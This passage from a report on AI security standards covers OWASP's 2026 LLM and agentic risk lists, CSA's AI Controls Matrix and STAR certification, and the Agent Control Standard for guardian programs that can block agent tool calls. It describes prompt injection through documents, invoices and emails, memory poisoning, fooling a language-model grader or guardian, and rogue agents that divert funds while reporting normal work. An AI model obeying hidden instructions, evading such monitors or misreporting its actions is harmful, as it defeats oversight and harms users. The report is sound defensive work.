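Invicti gives the example of an assistant that reviews a company's code and reports anything that looks broken. The assistant invents a flaw and marks it as critical, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. If the assistant could also change the live system, it might try to fix code that was working.

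Strict permissions help less here than with the other two risks, since a summary can mislead its reader even if the model has no tools. OWASP instead recommends checking claims before anyone acts on them. Under "Ground Claims Before Action", the application must support an output with a current and authoritative source. The "Claim-Check-Act" pattern separates making a claim from acting on it. In Invicti's example, the assistant would first state where the flaw is. A separate step would check that part of the code, and the application would file the report only if the check confirmed the flaw.

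Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* argues that voters underrate misinformation because security staff think mainly about attackers. That explanation is reasonable, but the company, which sells tools for verifying code, also concludes from OWASP's incident records that the most expensive failures involve no attacker. The records don't support that conclusion, because OWASP counted how often each kind of failure occurs, not how much it costs.

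### How OWASP calculates the ranking

OWASP based the earlier editions on practitioners' judgement alone. Wilson told ReversingLabs that 2026 was the first time the project had enough incident data to influence the result.

The team collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It then built classifiers, programs that sort the records by type of risk, and dropped the 1,075 records that lacked enough detail to classify, leaving 6,639 (86%). Practitioners also voted on which risks matter most. The vote counts for about 75% of the final ranking and the incident data for about 25%. The project leaders gave the vote more weight because they regard the list as a consensus product and did not want one unusual year of data to override the vote.

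In this example of how the weights work, all the numbers and the scale from 0 to 100 are invented. The combined score is 0.75 times the vote score plus 0.25 times the incident score.

| Invented risk | Vote score | Incident score | Combined score | Place by vote | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 5 | 72.50 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 70 | 75 | 71.25 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 60.00 | 3 | 3 |
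| D | 40 | 15 | 33.75 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 30 | 90 | 45.00 | 5 | 4 |

Risk E has the most incidents but rises only from fifth place to fourth. Each combined score is the vote score moved a quarter of the way towards the incident score. This adds 15 points to E's score, enough to pass D but not C. Risk A has the fewest incidents but still comes first because it had a large lead in the vote. If B had scored 72 in the vote instead of 70, its combined score would have been 72.75 and it would have overtaken A.

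The weights alone are not enough to reproduce the ranking, because the scale also affects the result. If OWASP averaged places instead of scores, a risk that came first in the vote and eleventh by incidents would get 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. A risk that came second in both would get 2 and take first place, since the lowest average would rank highest.

OWASP's leaders say that a quarter weight can shift an entry by "a tier" when its rankings by vote and by incidents differ widely. Misinformation fits that description, since it ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top by incidents. It finished seventh, two places higher than in 2025. By contrast, Mend.io attributes the larger rise of unbounded consumption to the vote.

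### The dispute over first place

Prompt injection would not be in the top ten if OWASP ranked risks on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." OWASP calls this a "defense effect". Invicti goes further and treats the low count as a measure of spending on defence, but gives no spending figures.

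The explanation could be right, but anyone could use it to defend a high rank for any risk with few incidents. It needs evidence beyond the low count itself, and there are at least three places to look for it.

If defences keep the number of prompt injection incidents low, the number should have been higher before companies built them. Citadelo writes that attackers exploit prompt injection less and less in live systems. But OWASP has compared the vote with incidents only once, so its data can't show whether incidents have declined.

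Another is the difference between careful and careless developers. Strong defences at some companies don't protect the many applications that small teams build quickly, and those should still produce plenty of records. Programmers have known for decades how to prevent most older kinds of injection flaw, yet GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page, part of a public vulnerability database, lists 10,779 vulnerabilities under the general heading for injection, more than OWASP's whole collection of AI records. The list includes an SQL injection flaw from 2025 in a small program for managing virus tests. The comparison is imperfect, since there is far more ordinary software than AI software and people have been recording its flaws for much longer. But it counts against the idea that good defence by experienced teams is enough to keep a type of flaw out of the databases.

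The most direct evidence would come from having security testers attack a large sample of live applications. If they rarely succeeded, OWASP's explanation would look much more plausible. If they often succeeded while recorded incidents stayed rare, the low count would need another explanation, such as attackers having little interest or incidents going unrecorded.

OWASP's own view of the defences makes the second result seem more likely. Wilson, who once thought that careful developers could largely avoid prompt injection, told ReversingLabs that attackers are now improving faster than models are at detecting them. Invicti says that there is mostly no defence against attacks through images, audio and video. OWASP could answer that the best defences limit the damage instead of blocking the attack, so that a successful attack causes no harm worth recording. That is probably true of some applications,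 but excessive agency was prominent in the incident records, which suggests that many others lack such limits.

### What the databases miss and overcount

Poor records may explain the low count at least as well as good defences do. A vulnerability database mainly lists flaws in products, often with the affected versions. A company that connects an assistant to its email with too many permissions has created a serious weakness, but there may be no faulty product to list. A provider that runs its own model can also fix a problem on its servers without telling anyone. Victims may see that data has leaked but never find the hidden instruction that caused it.

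The gaps were already known in 2015, when OSVDB's *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)*, a post from another vulnerability database, criticized news stories that drew trends from such counts. It noted that CVE, the standard public list of vulnerabilities, isn't guaranteed to include everything that people disclose. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act won't close the gap for AI agents. Since 11 September 2026 it has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours, but as Constantin notes, it applies to products and not to the way a company deploys an agent.

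OWASP's classification may lower the count further. It includes both methods of attack, such as prompt injection, and harms, such as data disclosure, and one attack can involve both. A classifier could easily file a record under disclosure if it says that an assistant leaked customer files but barely mentions how. The 1,075 records without enough detail may include more cases of this kind.

Other risks may be overcounted. A vulnerability database records flaws that someone has found, whether or not anyone has exploited them, so "incident" is too strong a word for many of its entries. Researchers also look most closely at popular open-source software, whose code they can read. Harm databases depend on people noticing and reporting problems. This may partly explain why misinformation ranks high by number of incidents, since a chatbot's false answer is easy to notice and can be recorded without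 tracing an attacker.

The danger of prompt injection therefore remains uncertain. Missing records are a reason not to drop it from the list, but they don't show that it belongs in first place. That ranking comes from the vote. OWASP's voters know the subject well, but they may favour the risk they work on most, and the project's sponsors sell products that defend against it.

The exact ranking of prompt injection and excessive agency matters little for application design, because strict permissions limit the damage from both, but it matters more for budgeting. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, told ReversingLabs that he would spend less on hardening a model's inputs and more on limiting what the model can reach. OWASP's advice supports this approach regardless of how many injections actually occur.

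### Limits of the list

Wilson and Lambros open the 2026 edition by telling developers to "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled". They want developers to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when an attacker fools the model. The advice is sound, but an auditor can't test whether a developer has followed it, because OWASP recommends minimal permissions and human approval for high-impact actions without defining "high" or explaining how to decide what is minimal.

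The list also covers only models used as components of an application. For a model that uses tools, keeps a memory between sessions and sets off further actions, OWASP refers readers to its separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The boundary is hard to draw because excessive agency, one of the risks on the LLM list, is largely about tools. Mend.io suggests asking of each AI component whether it can call tools, whether it remembers earlier sessions and what it can change. To answer, a company needs to know which AI components it has, and Mend.io thinks very few large companies do.

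An appendix maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks, where readers can find more detailed requirements. It replaces the links that the 2025 edition put under each entry, and it lists the version of each framework so that a later update doesn't make the mapping wrong without readers noticing. The mapping only points to related requirements, and a company that meets them may still be exposed to the risk. But one of the nine frameworks is the Cloud Security Alliance's AICM, which has the numbered, auditable controls that the Top 10 lacks.

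## The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix and STAR certification

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) wrote the AI Controls Matrix (AICM) with audits in mind. Each control has a sentence or two on what a company must do and instructions for the auditor. CSA bases its STAR for AI programme on these controls.

### What the matrix contains

The AICM is a spreadsheet of 247 control objectives in 18 domains, such as logging, human resources, and identity and access management. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, by CSA research analyst Bregkou (2026), explains that the AICM extends the older Cloud Controls Matrix and that only one domain, Model Security, is entirely new. Much of the AICM is therefore ordinary security, requiring companies to synchronise their clocks, keep spare equipment and get their property back from departing staff. CSA also added AI controls to the older domains. The logging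 domain, for example, now covers what users send to a model and what the model returns.

CSA assigns five attributes to each control, which Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) lists:

- **Control type** separates controls for risks unique to AI from those that also apply to cloud services.
- **Applicability and ownership** shows which company in the supply chain is responsible.
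- **Architectural relevance** shows which part of the system the control concerns.
- **Lifecycle relevance** gives the stage of the model's life, from preparation to retirement.
- **Threat category** gives the danger, such as data poisoning.

A company can filter the spreadsheet by these attributes. For example, a company that trains its own model could select only the controls against data poisoning that apply before release. This saves a lot of reading, but the company then depends on CSA having labelled every control correctly.

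The June 2026 update, version 1.1, was modest. It increased the number of controls from 243 in July 2025 to 247 and aligned the wording with the latest Cloud Controls Matrix. The version 1 download, which CSA last updated in October 2025, already included the questionnaire, implementation guidelines, auditing guidelines and mappings to other frameworks that Virtualization Review emphasized more than the controls. The main new document is a mapping to AIUC-1, the certification for AI agents.

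CSA also renumbered some controls. In Open Security Architecture's copy of version 1.0.3, IAM-13 covers uniquely identifiable users and IAM-14 covers strong authentication. In CSA's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* for version 1.1, the same controls are IAM-12 and IAM-13. A contract that requires a supplier to meet IAM-13 therefore needs to give the version, just as a citation of an OWASP Top 10 entry does.

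### Who is responsible for which control

Several companies usually contribute to one AI service, so CSA divides responsibility among five roles. The last column of this table applies them to an invented case, a hospital that buys a tool for summarising patients' notes.

| Role | What the company does | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Develops, trains and distributes models, including fine-tuned ones | The developer of the language model |
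| Orchestrated service provider | Offers a platform that integrates and governs models for businesses | The platform that connects the tool to the model |
| Application provider | Builds the application that people use | The seller of the tool |
| AI customer | Uses AI services, platforms or applications | The hospital |
| Cloud service provider | Runs the underlying infrastructure | The owner of the data centre |

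One company can have several roles. If the seller fine-tunes the model on medical notes, it also becomes a model provider under CSA's definition and has to consider training controls that it could otherwise have left to the developer.

CSA publishes separate implementation and auditing guidelines for each role. This helps prevent a common failure in which two companies each assume the other has dealt with a problem. The division is obvious for some controls, such as locking the doors of the data centre, which only the cloud provider can do. Prompt injection is harder to assign because the application, the platform and the model all process the same prompt.

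### The Model Security domain

The 13 controls in the Model Security domain (MDS) protect the model itself:

| Control | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| MDS-01 Training pipeline security | Secure the process that produces the model, including its data and code |
| MDS-02 Model artifact scanning | Scan model files for vulnerabilities and attacks at each stage and each handover |
| MDS-03 Model documentation | Write, approve and maintain documentation for its models |
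| MDS-04 Model documentation requirements | Set a minimum standard for that documentation |
| MDS-05 Model documentation validation | Check that the documentation matches the current model |
| MDS-06 Adversarial attack analysis | Work out which attacks threaten each model |
| MDS-07 Model hardening | Make the model more resistant to those attacks |
| MDS-08 Model integrity checks | Compare cryptographic hashes of model files to detect unauthorised changes |
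| MDS-09 Model signing | Sign models cryptographically and verify the signatures |
| MDS-10 Continuous monitoring | Watch for sudden changes in the model's performance |
| MDS-11 Model failure | Assess how the model and its servers could fail, and prepare for it |
| MDS-12 Open model risk assessment | Evaluate and monitor the risks of open models |
| MDS-13 Secure model format | Save models in secure file formats |

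The controls on hashes and signatures are the easiest to audit. SANS recommends checking the hashes "periodically", whereas CSA requires a check at least once a year and whenever the model changes hands. If a company did only the minimum, an attacker who replaced the model the day after a check could go unnoticed for almost a year. MDS-09 closes most of this gap by also requiring the company to verify the signature every time it loads the model from storage.

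Under MDS-06, the first of the two controls on attacks, the company ranks possible attacks on each model by feasibility, likelihood and impact, based on the model's design, training data and intended use. Under MDS-07, it hardens the model against those attacks. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) tells auditors to verify that the company has simulated the most important attacks, for example through red-team exercises, and to confirm from the test results that the hardening works. The company decides which attacks are important, and CSA sets no maximum for how many may succeed. The OWASP AI Exchange likewise lets the company set the acceptable error rate.

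The instructions to auditors have some weak spots. For open models, whose parameters anyone can download, they list defensive distillation as an example of a mitigation to look for, even though Carlini and Wagner broke it. An auditor who follows the list without knowing the research could give a company credit for using this defence.

MDS-13 addresses malware in model files. A model from a public website may contain malware because some file formats can run code when a program loads the model. In the guidelines for model providers, the audit steps for this control describe the duties of an orchestrated service provider, probably because CSA copied them from the wrong document. The auditor of a model provider has to adapt them.

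Bregkou includes prompt injection among the threats that the Model Security domain addresses. Auditors consider it under MDS-06, but AIS-15, a control in the application security domain, addresses it most directly.

### AIS-15, from the wording to the audit

CSA calls this control "Prompt Differentation", and searches of the documents need to use that misspelling. The control requires mechanisms that enable a model to "clearly distinguish" the user's instructions from data and from the developer's system instructions. In the hospital example, a patient's notes are data, so the model should not carry out a command hidden in them.

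Current language models do not enforce a security boundary within a prompt, as *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains, so no company can fully meet this requirement. Developers can still make confusion less likely. OpenAI trained models to rank instructions by how much they should trust the source, and found that the models became more robust to injections hidden in tool output. Some attacks will still get through, so an auditor can only judge whether a company has reduced the risk enough, and CSA doesn't define how much is enough.

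#### Implementation

CSA gives application providers and model providers the same six general steps. Both have to write a policy, assign responsibility, document the methods, review them at least once a year, train staff, and test and monitor the result. The advice specific to each role is only three sentences long.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers* recommend that the seller of the hospital's tool tag the user's input in the interface and put it into a standard template before passing it on. The Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers* instead recommend border strings, fixed markers that show where each kind of text begins, and data marking, which attaches labels to data. This division makes sense because the seller knows which text came from a doctor and which from a patient's file, while the model's developer knows which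 markers the model recognises. They have to agree on the markers, or the seller's labels will be of little use to the model.

Markers have two weaknesses. An attacker who knows the marker for system instructions can type it into a document, so the application has to remove or neutralise any copies. The model may also follow a command in text correctly labelled as data. Training of the kind OpenAI describes addresses the second weakness, but CSA doesn't mention it in the AIS-15 guidance for model providers. A developer could include this training under model hardening.

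#### The questionnaire

The AI-CAIQ turns the controls into questions that a company answers about itself. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) gives the example "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" and has a section for justifying each answer with evidence. For AIS-15, the tool's seller would in effect state whether and how it separates instructions from data, and which part of the work it leaves to others.

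The questionnaire has 320 questions for 247 controls. If every control has at least one question, at least 174 have only one, so a single yes may have to cover a complicated control.

A yes can also hide a known problem. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025), a company may answer yes when a control has minor gaps, as long as it documents them with a plan and target date for fixing them. This is reasonable, because few companies implement every control perfectly and a strict rule would encourage them to hide their gaps. But the company decides what counts as minor. If the seller's tool labelled what doctors type but not the text of patients' files, the seller could call that gap minor, even though the files are what an outside attacker can reach most easily. The hospital would learn of the gap only by reading the explanation next to the yes.

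#### The audit

Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* divide the audit of AIS-15 into four stages:

1. The auditor interviews the people who design the product and its prompts, and reads their documentation.
2. The auditor obtains a list of every feature that uses a model and compares it with the code, release notes and programming interfaces, so that the company can't leave out a risky one. The auditor then sorts the features by risk.
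3. The auditor inspects a sample of the features. The company should assemble each prompt on its own servers, mark the user's text clearly, and store system instructions separately with a record of changes. The auditor also tries to defeat the separation, for example by typing the company's own markers, putting commands into data fields or changing the text's encoding.
4. The auditor evaluates how well the separation works and whether the company keeps testing it against new attacks.

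The attacks in the third stage make this a much better audit than a review of policies. The main weakness is that CSA doesn't specify how many attacks an auditor should try or what success rate means the company fails. An auditor following the guidelines might try ten attacks, see them all fail and be satisfied, while another, also following them, might try ten thousand against the same product and succeed fifty times.

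Some of the other checks offer little protection. Auditors check whether the interface labels its input fields clearly, which helps honest users but doesn't stop an attacker who hides a command in a document. They also verify that users never see the raw system instructions. They can confirm that the application doesn't display them, but OWASP advises developers to assume that users can get the model to reveal them.

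The audit is less demanding for AI customers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers* contain seven checks for AIS-15 and focus on customers that build their own AI systems. The check for whether the model resists attempts to override its instructions is required only "if applicable". A hospital that buys an AI tool can't see how the seller constructs its prompts, so it has to rely on the seller's evidence.

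#### Evidence that would satisfy an auditor

CSA leaves the final judgement to the auditor, but its guidelines suggest what a convincing set of evidence from the seller would include:

- a design document that shows how the tool separates the doctor's request, the patient's notes and the seller's own instructions
- a complete list of the tool's AI features, which the auditor can check against the code
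- the prompt templates and the code that fills them in, with a history of changes
- the results of attacks on the sampled features, including the ones that succeeded and what the seller did about them
- guidelines for developers, and records of tests after later changes.

The attack results deserve the most weight, because everything else on the list could be in order and the tool could still follow a command in a patient's notes.

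Other AICM controls limit the harm when this happens. One requires companies to isolate AI tools and plugins from the rest of the system, and IAM-05 requires least privilege. CSA tells auditors to check isolation by reviewing evidence such as the company's penetration test reports, but doesn't tell them to run their own attacks. This is a pity, because isolation is easier to test conclusively than a model's judgement. A test can show whether the plugin can reach the hospital's payroll database.

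### STAR for AI Level 1

Level 1 opened on 23 October 2025, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's published schedule. A company answers the AI-CAIQ and publishes its answers in the public STAR Registry. This verifies only that the company has made those statements publicly.

CSA's use of the word "certification" hides whether a third party has audited the company. In *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, CSA promises companies a "STAR for AI Level 1 certification", but explains on the same page that Level 1 involves no third-party audit. A buyer who sees "certification" in a sales brochure should ask which level it refers to.

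Companies can also submit their answers to Valid-AI-ted, a service that uses a language model to grade them. A company that passes gets a badge on its registry listing. The badge means the answers meet CSA's benchmarks for "completeness, clarity, and governance maturity", according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025). CSA bases these benchmarks on its implementation and auditing guidelines.

This kind of grading can be useful because a language model can quickly go through 320 answers and find those that are vague or address only half of the question. But it can't check whether the company has installed the filter it describes, and a company with a weak filter could outscore one with a strong filter by describing it better. The grader also reads text written by a company that wants a high score, which creates a risk of prompt injection. Since the answers are public, a company caught trying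 to manipulate the grader would at least be embarrassed.

### The two versions of Level 2

CSA appears to have launched Level 2 twice, in November 2025 and November 2026. Both dates are correct, and the requirements changed between them.

The first version became available on 20 November 2025, and Microsoft and Zendesk were the first holders. To qualify, a company needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited certification body, a completed AI-CAIQ and a Valid-AI-ted score. This meant that an outside auditor checked how the company managed AI and software graded the company's description of its controls, but the requirements did not include an outside audit of the AICM controls themselves.

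The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covered only part of the AICM. Bregkou's later comparison found that the standard fully covers 145 of the 247 controls in version 1.1, and that it addresses even those at the management level. The first Level 2 certification relied on the company's own account for much of the matrix.

CSA was open that this arrangement was temporary and called it an "initial version" at the time. Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001* (Om_Vaiti, 2025), used a name that describes the requirements better, since only the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate came from an outside auditor.

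CSA prepared the second version in March 2026. CSA's *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (2026) set out what a certification body must do to assess the AICM as part of an ISO audit. On the same day, CSA's *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (2026) introduced a maturity model that auditors use to score how effectively a company implements and manages its controls.

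In November 2026, Catugal (2026), in *Cloud Security Alliance launches verified AI assurance level*, reported the launch of Level 2 without mentioning the earlier version. There are now three routes to certification:

- **ISO/IEC 27001 and the AICM.** This suits a company that already has a certificate for information security and doesn't want a second one for AI management.
- **ISO/IEC 42001 and the AICM.** Here the company has a certified AI management system, and the auditor adds the AICM's controls for AI and cloud security.
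- **Both ISO standards and the AICM.** CSA describes this as the broadest route and recommends it to companies in highly regulated industries.

All three also require a questionnaire that has passed Valid-AI-ted. A separate attestation route extends a company's existing SOC 2 programme to the AI controls.

Even specialists may describe the old requirements. *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*, a comparison by the audit firm Linford & Co, includes the figures for version 1.1 but still lists an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as a requirement for the highest level. That was correct before November 2026, but now only two of the three certification routes require the certificate. A buyer who sees "Level 2" therefore needs to know when the company obtained it and by which route.

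### What each level verifies

| Level | Who assesses | What the result verifies | Does the assessor attack the AI system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | The company | It has published its answers | No |
| Level 1 with Valid-AI-ted | A language model | The answers are complete and clear, and describe mature governance | No |
| Level 2, first version (2025) | A certification body for ISO/IEC 42001; a language model for the answers | The AI management system meets the standard, and the answers pass the grading | Not required |
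| Level 2 certification (2026) | A certification body | One or two management systems meet their ISO standards, and the company implements and manages the AICM controls | Possibly, for some controls |
| Level 2 attestation (2026) | A SOC 2 auditor | The AI controls are well designed and operate | Possibly, for some controls |

The published material shows only that an auditor might test a company's AI security controls directly. An auditor who follows the guidelines for AIS-15 will attack a sample of an application's features, but Bregkou describes the auditing guidelines as "assessment recommendations", so an auditor may have some freedom to do less. For the Model Security controls, the auditor mainly reads the results of the company's own tests.

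The maturity score doesn't show how often attacks succeed either, because it reflects something broader: how effectively a company implements and manages its controls. The seller of the hospital's tool could have a documented process for separating instructions from data, train its developers every year and fix problems on schedule. It would deserve a good score for management even if one attack in twenty still worked.

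Attestation has a similar limit. An auditor could sample requests and confirm that the input filter processed each one. This shows that the filter was running, but not that it can recognise a well-disguised command.

Auditors have therefore probably tested some AI systems with a Level 2 listing by attacking them directly, and probably have not done so for others, but both get the same badge. A buyer can find out by asking the supplier whether the auditor attacked the product, which features were in the sample and how many attempts succeeded.

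### The value of STAR for AI to buyers

The best argument for STAR for AI is that it saves work and makes suppliers commit to their answers. Without a standard questionnaire, every customer has to write its own, and a supplier with hundreds of customers has to answer hundreds of them. A small hospital is unlikely to have anyone able to write 320 good questions about AI security. With the registry, it can read the answers before talking to a salesperson, compare two suppliers on the same control and attach the answers to a contract.

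OneShield, which makes software for insurers, listed its AI Hub in the STAR registry on 4 November 2025, less than two weeks after Level 1 opened. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for AI Hub* (2025) describes a product that supports work such as claims and billing. An insurer can use the questionnaire to find out how OneShield says it protects the data involved, and can ask about any answer that lacks detail. It should also check which version OneShield answered, because CSA has since updated the questionnaire.

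Publishing the answers gives suppliers a reason to be honest, because competitors, former employees and journalists can read them and could expose a false answer that might go unnoticed in a private questionnaire. This works best for simple facts, such as whether a company signs its models. It works less well for AIS-15, because a company can sincerely but wrongly believe that it separates instructions from data effectively.

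The main objection is that the programme mostly assesses documents rather than defences. This objection applies fully to Level 1, with or without the badge, but less to Level 2, where an outside auditor examines the controls. Daniele Catteddu, CSA's chief technology officer, told Catugal that Level 2 helps organisations provide "tangible evidence of the controls and practices supporting their AI systems". That fairly describes an audit which finds that the controls exist, but it would mislead buyers who took it as evidence that the controls stop attacks.

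Documents are still useful, because attacks alone can't reveal everything a buyer needs to know. A tester who sends hostile prompts to the hospital's tool won't learn how many of the seller's employees can replace the model, whether anybody checks its signature or how quickly a departing engineer loses access. Test results also go out of date quickly. If the developer updates the model a month after the audit, the tool may react differently to the same attack even though none of the seller's documents have changed.

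CSA could answer much of the objection without a new programme. It could require Level 2 auditors to carry out the attacks already described in its AIS-15 guidelines, set a minimum number of attempts, and publish the success rate with the date and model version. Suppliers might resist, since any accurate figure for prompt injection would probably be above zero. CSA also has a reason to keep the programme attractive to them, because its income depends partly on such companies. But a published rate would let the hospital compare how well two tools withstand attacks, which the current badges do not.

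## Standards for AI agents

An AI agent can do harm directly because it has permission to send email, change records or spend money, whereas a language model that only writes text does harm when somebody reads or uses the text. Filters can't catch every hostile instruction, so security bodies now focus more on limiting what an agent can do when one gets through. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's September 2026 announcement, Rick Caccia, whose company WitnessAI sponsors the project, describes the change as a move "from what a model can say to what a system can do".

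Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for finding a tool, calling it and receiving the result. Microsoft points out that MCP doesn't define a control layer to decide whether a call should run. Microsoft recommends checking every call against fixed rules that allow it, deny it or require approval. An instruction to the agent such as "never pay a new supplier" is a poor substitute, since the model may not follow it.

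Five documents try to fill the gap, and they are at very different stages:

| Document | Publisher | Kind of document | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP GenAI Security Project | Risk list | Published in December 2025 |
| Agent Control Standard (ACS) | OWASP GenAI Security Project, since September 2026 | Technical specification | Early version, 0.1.0, published in May 2026 |
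| AIUC-1 | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Certification standard | Published, with certified companies |
| SAFE guidelines | Open Secure AI Alliance | Guidance | Introduced in August 2026 |
| Catastrophic Risk Annex | Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) | Addition to the AICM | Planned, with work scheduled until December 2027 |

### The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications

The LLM list treats the model as a component of an application, and the agentic list treats it as an actor. A model that drafts replies for an employee to check is a component. If the same model reads the inbox and sends the replies itself, it is an actor, and a hostile email results in a bad message to a customer instead of a bad draft for the employee to check.

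The third column of this table applies the ten entries to an invented agent that pays a company's invoices. The descriptions of the last six entries follow those of Auth0, a company that sells login software.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Untrusted content redirects the agent's objective | A hidden line in an invoice tells the agent to pay another account |
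| ASI02 Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | It pays the same invoice fifty times |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Credentials let the agent, or an attacker, go beyond the intended scope | The agent's login also opens the payroll system |
| ASI04 Supply chain | An outside tool or other component is malicious or faulty | A connector to the accounting system copies every invoice to a stranger |
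| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent generates and runs a command that lets an attacker take over the system | It writes a script to open a strange attachment |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | An attacker plants false data in the agent's memory | It remembers the wrong bank details for a supplier |
| ASI07 Insecure communication between agents | Agents exchange messages without proper authentication | A forged message appears to come from the agent that approves payments |
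| ASI08 Cascading failures | One fault spreads through a network of agents | A wrong exchange rate affects ordering, budgets and payments |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A persuasive agent leads a person into an unsafe action | A manager approves a false payment because the explanation sounds right |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | A compromised agent departs from its intended scope | It moves small sums while reporting normal work |

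The OWASP GenAI Security Project's launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025), links the early entries on its list to known cases. It links goal hijack to EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data, and tool misuse to a case involving Amazon Q, a coding assistant. These two cases show that the risks are real, but not how common they are.

OWASP's entry on human-agent trust exploitation complicates its advice on human approval. The LLM list recommends approval for actions with serious consequences, but Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes attackers who use emotional manipulation or fake explanations to obtain it. Approval works better if a manager can compare the agent's account of a payment with facts from outside the agent, such as the supplier's bank details in the accounting system.

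OWASP's main principle for agents is "least agency", which Aikido, a security vendor, explains as granting only the autonomy that a safe, bounded task requires. Least privilege would allow an agent that pays invoices to access the payment system, because it needs that access. Least agency also covers whether the agent should pay without a person's approval, which for many companies will depend on the amount.

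Like the LLM list, the agentic list has no audit criteria, but other documents help put it into practice. Trent (2026), in *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, pairs the entries with controls and ways to detect attacks. He also finds the same themes in guidance issued in May 2026 by the cybersecurity agencies of five English-speaking countries. That guidance recommends giving agents low-risk tasks first and treating each agent as a separate identity. In November 2026 the OWASP GenAI Security Project added *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, a guide for builders and defenders that covers architecture, access, runtime protection and testing for single agents and groups of agents.

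### How the Agent Control Standard works

The Agent Control Standard is a format for messages between an agent and a separate "guardian" program that can stop the agent. It has three parts. *Instrument* defines hooks, points at which the agent's software must pause and report what is about to happen. *Trace* defines records of what happened, in formats that security teams' monitoring tools already read. *Inspect* defines a bill of materials for agents.

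A May 2026 draft of version 0.1.0 from the Agent Control Standard project defines 16 hooks, which cover the start and end of a session, user messages, tool calls and their results, document searches, memory, and the creation of new agents. At each hook, the guardian can return one of five decisions: allow, deny, modify, ask or defer. The project's launch announcement mentions only the first three.

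#### One tool call

OWASP's *Supported hooks* page gives a worked example for the Agent Observability Standard (AOS), a very similar specification with the three basic decisions. An older version of the ACS home page matches the AOS page almost word for word, so the two very probably share an origin. In the example, a personal assistant manages somebody's email and can send text messages:

1. An email arrives with a warning about a new sign-in to the owner's Google account. A hook fires before the assistant receives it, and the guardian could block the email here.
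2. The model selects a tool called send_sms. Before the tool runs, the assistant's software sends the guardian the phone number, the text ("Urgent security alert from Google!!") and the model's stated reason. It adds the assistant's name, instructions and version, the session number and the time.
3. The guardian checks the request against the company's policy. If it returns "allow", the tool sends the message. If it returns "deny", the tool doesn't run. With "modify", the tool runs with inputs that the guardian has changed, for example the owner's registered number in place of an unknown one.
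4. The tool runs and reports no error. Another hook fires before the assistant uses this result. The guardian can withhold the result from the assistant, but it can't recall the text message.

The choice of email makes this a better test than OWASP may have intended, because attackers often disguise phishing as a security alert. If the email is fake, the assistant passes the attacker's warning to the owner in a message the owner has good reason to trust. A guardian that checks only the phone number would allow that message.

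An optional part of ACS would help here by labeling data with its origin and the data it was derived from. The guardian could then detect that the text message derives from an outsider's email, and the company could forbid such messages or add a warning to them. The model's stated reason is much weaker evidence, since an attacker who has manipulated the model may have influenced the reason too.

"Modify" is useful when a request is legitimate but too broad. In another example, from OWASP's *Agent Observability Standard* overview, an agent requests every field for every customer in a database. The guardian changes the query to return only the names and ID numbers of at most 100 customers.

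ACS standardises the checkpoint but leaves the policy to the company, so a guardian with bad rules can still conform. The guardian can also check only what the hooks report. If an agent tries to run a script, the hooks may report a single harmless-looking command and nothing about what the script does next, which is a reason to combine hooks with isolation. If the guardian is a language model, an attacker may be able to fool it with the same hidden text.

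#### The bill of materials

An agent's bill of materials is a list of its models, tools, MCP servers, document sources, memory stores and the other agents it works with. SANS recommends a similar record for AI systems in general. The ACS version is meant for use while the agent runs. The agent sends the list to the guardian at the start of each session, and the guardian can refuse the session if the list includes a banned model or tool.

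Agents can also gain new tools during a session, so ACS defines a second message that reports changes and lets the guardian block a new component as it appears. Both messages belong to optional profiles. A product that supports only the basic profile sends a single list per session and doesn't report later changes.

The mandatory core is fairly small. It requires hooks for the start and end of a session, the incoming message or trigger, the tool call, its result and the agent's response. It only recommends the memory hooks, so a conforming product might not check for memory poisoning. The core also requires a log in which each entry's hash depends on the earlier ones, so that nobody can delete an entry from the middle undetected. Only the audit profile requires the hash to cover the content of each request. Without that profile, the log in the example could prove that a tool call took place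 but might not reveal a later change to the recorded phone number. A buyer told that a product "supports ACS" should ask which profiles it supports.

#### Who built it and who uses it

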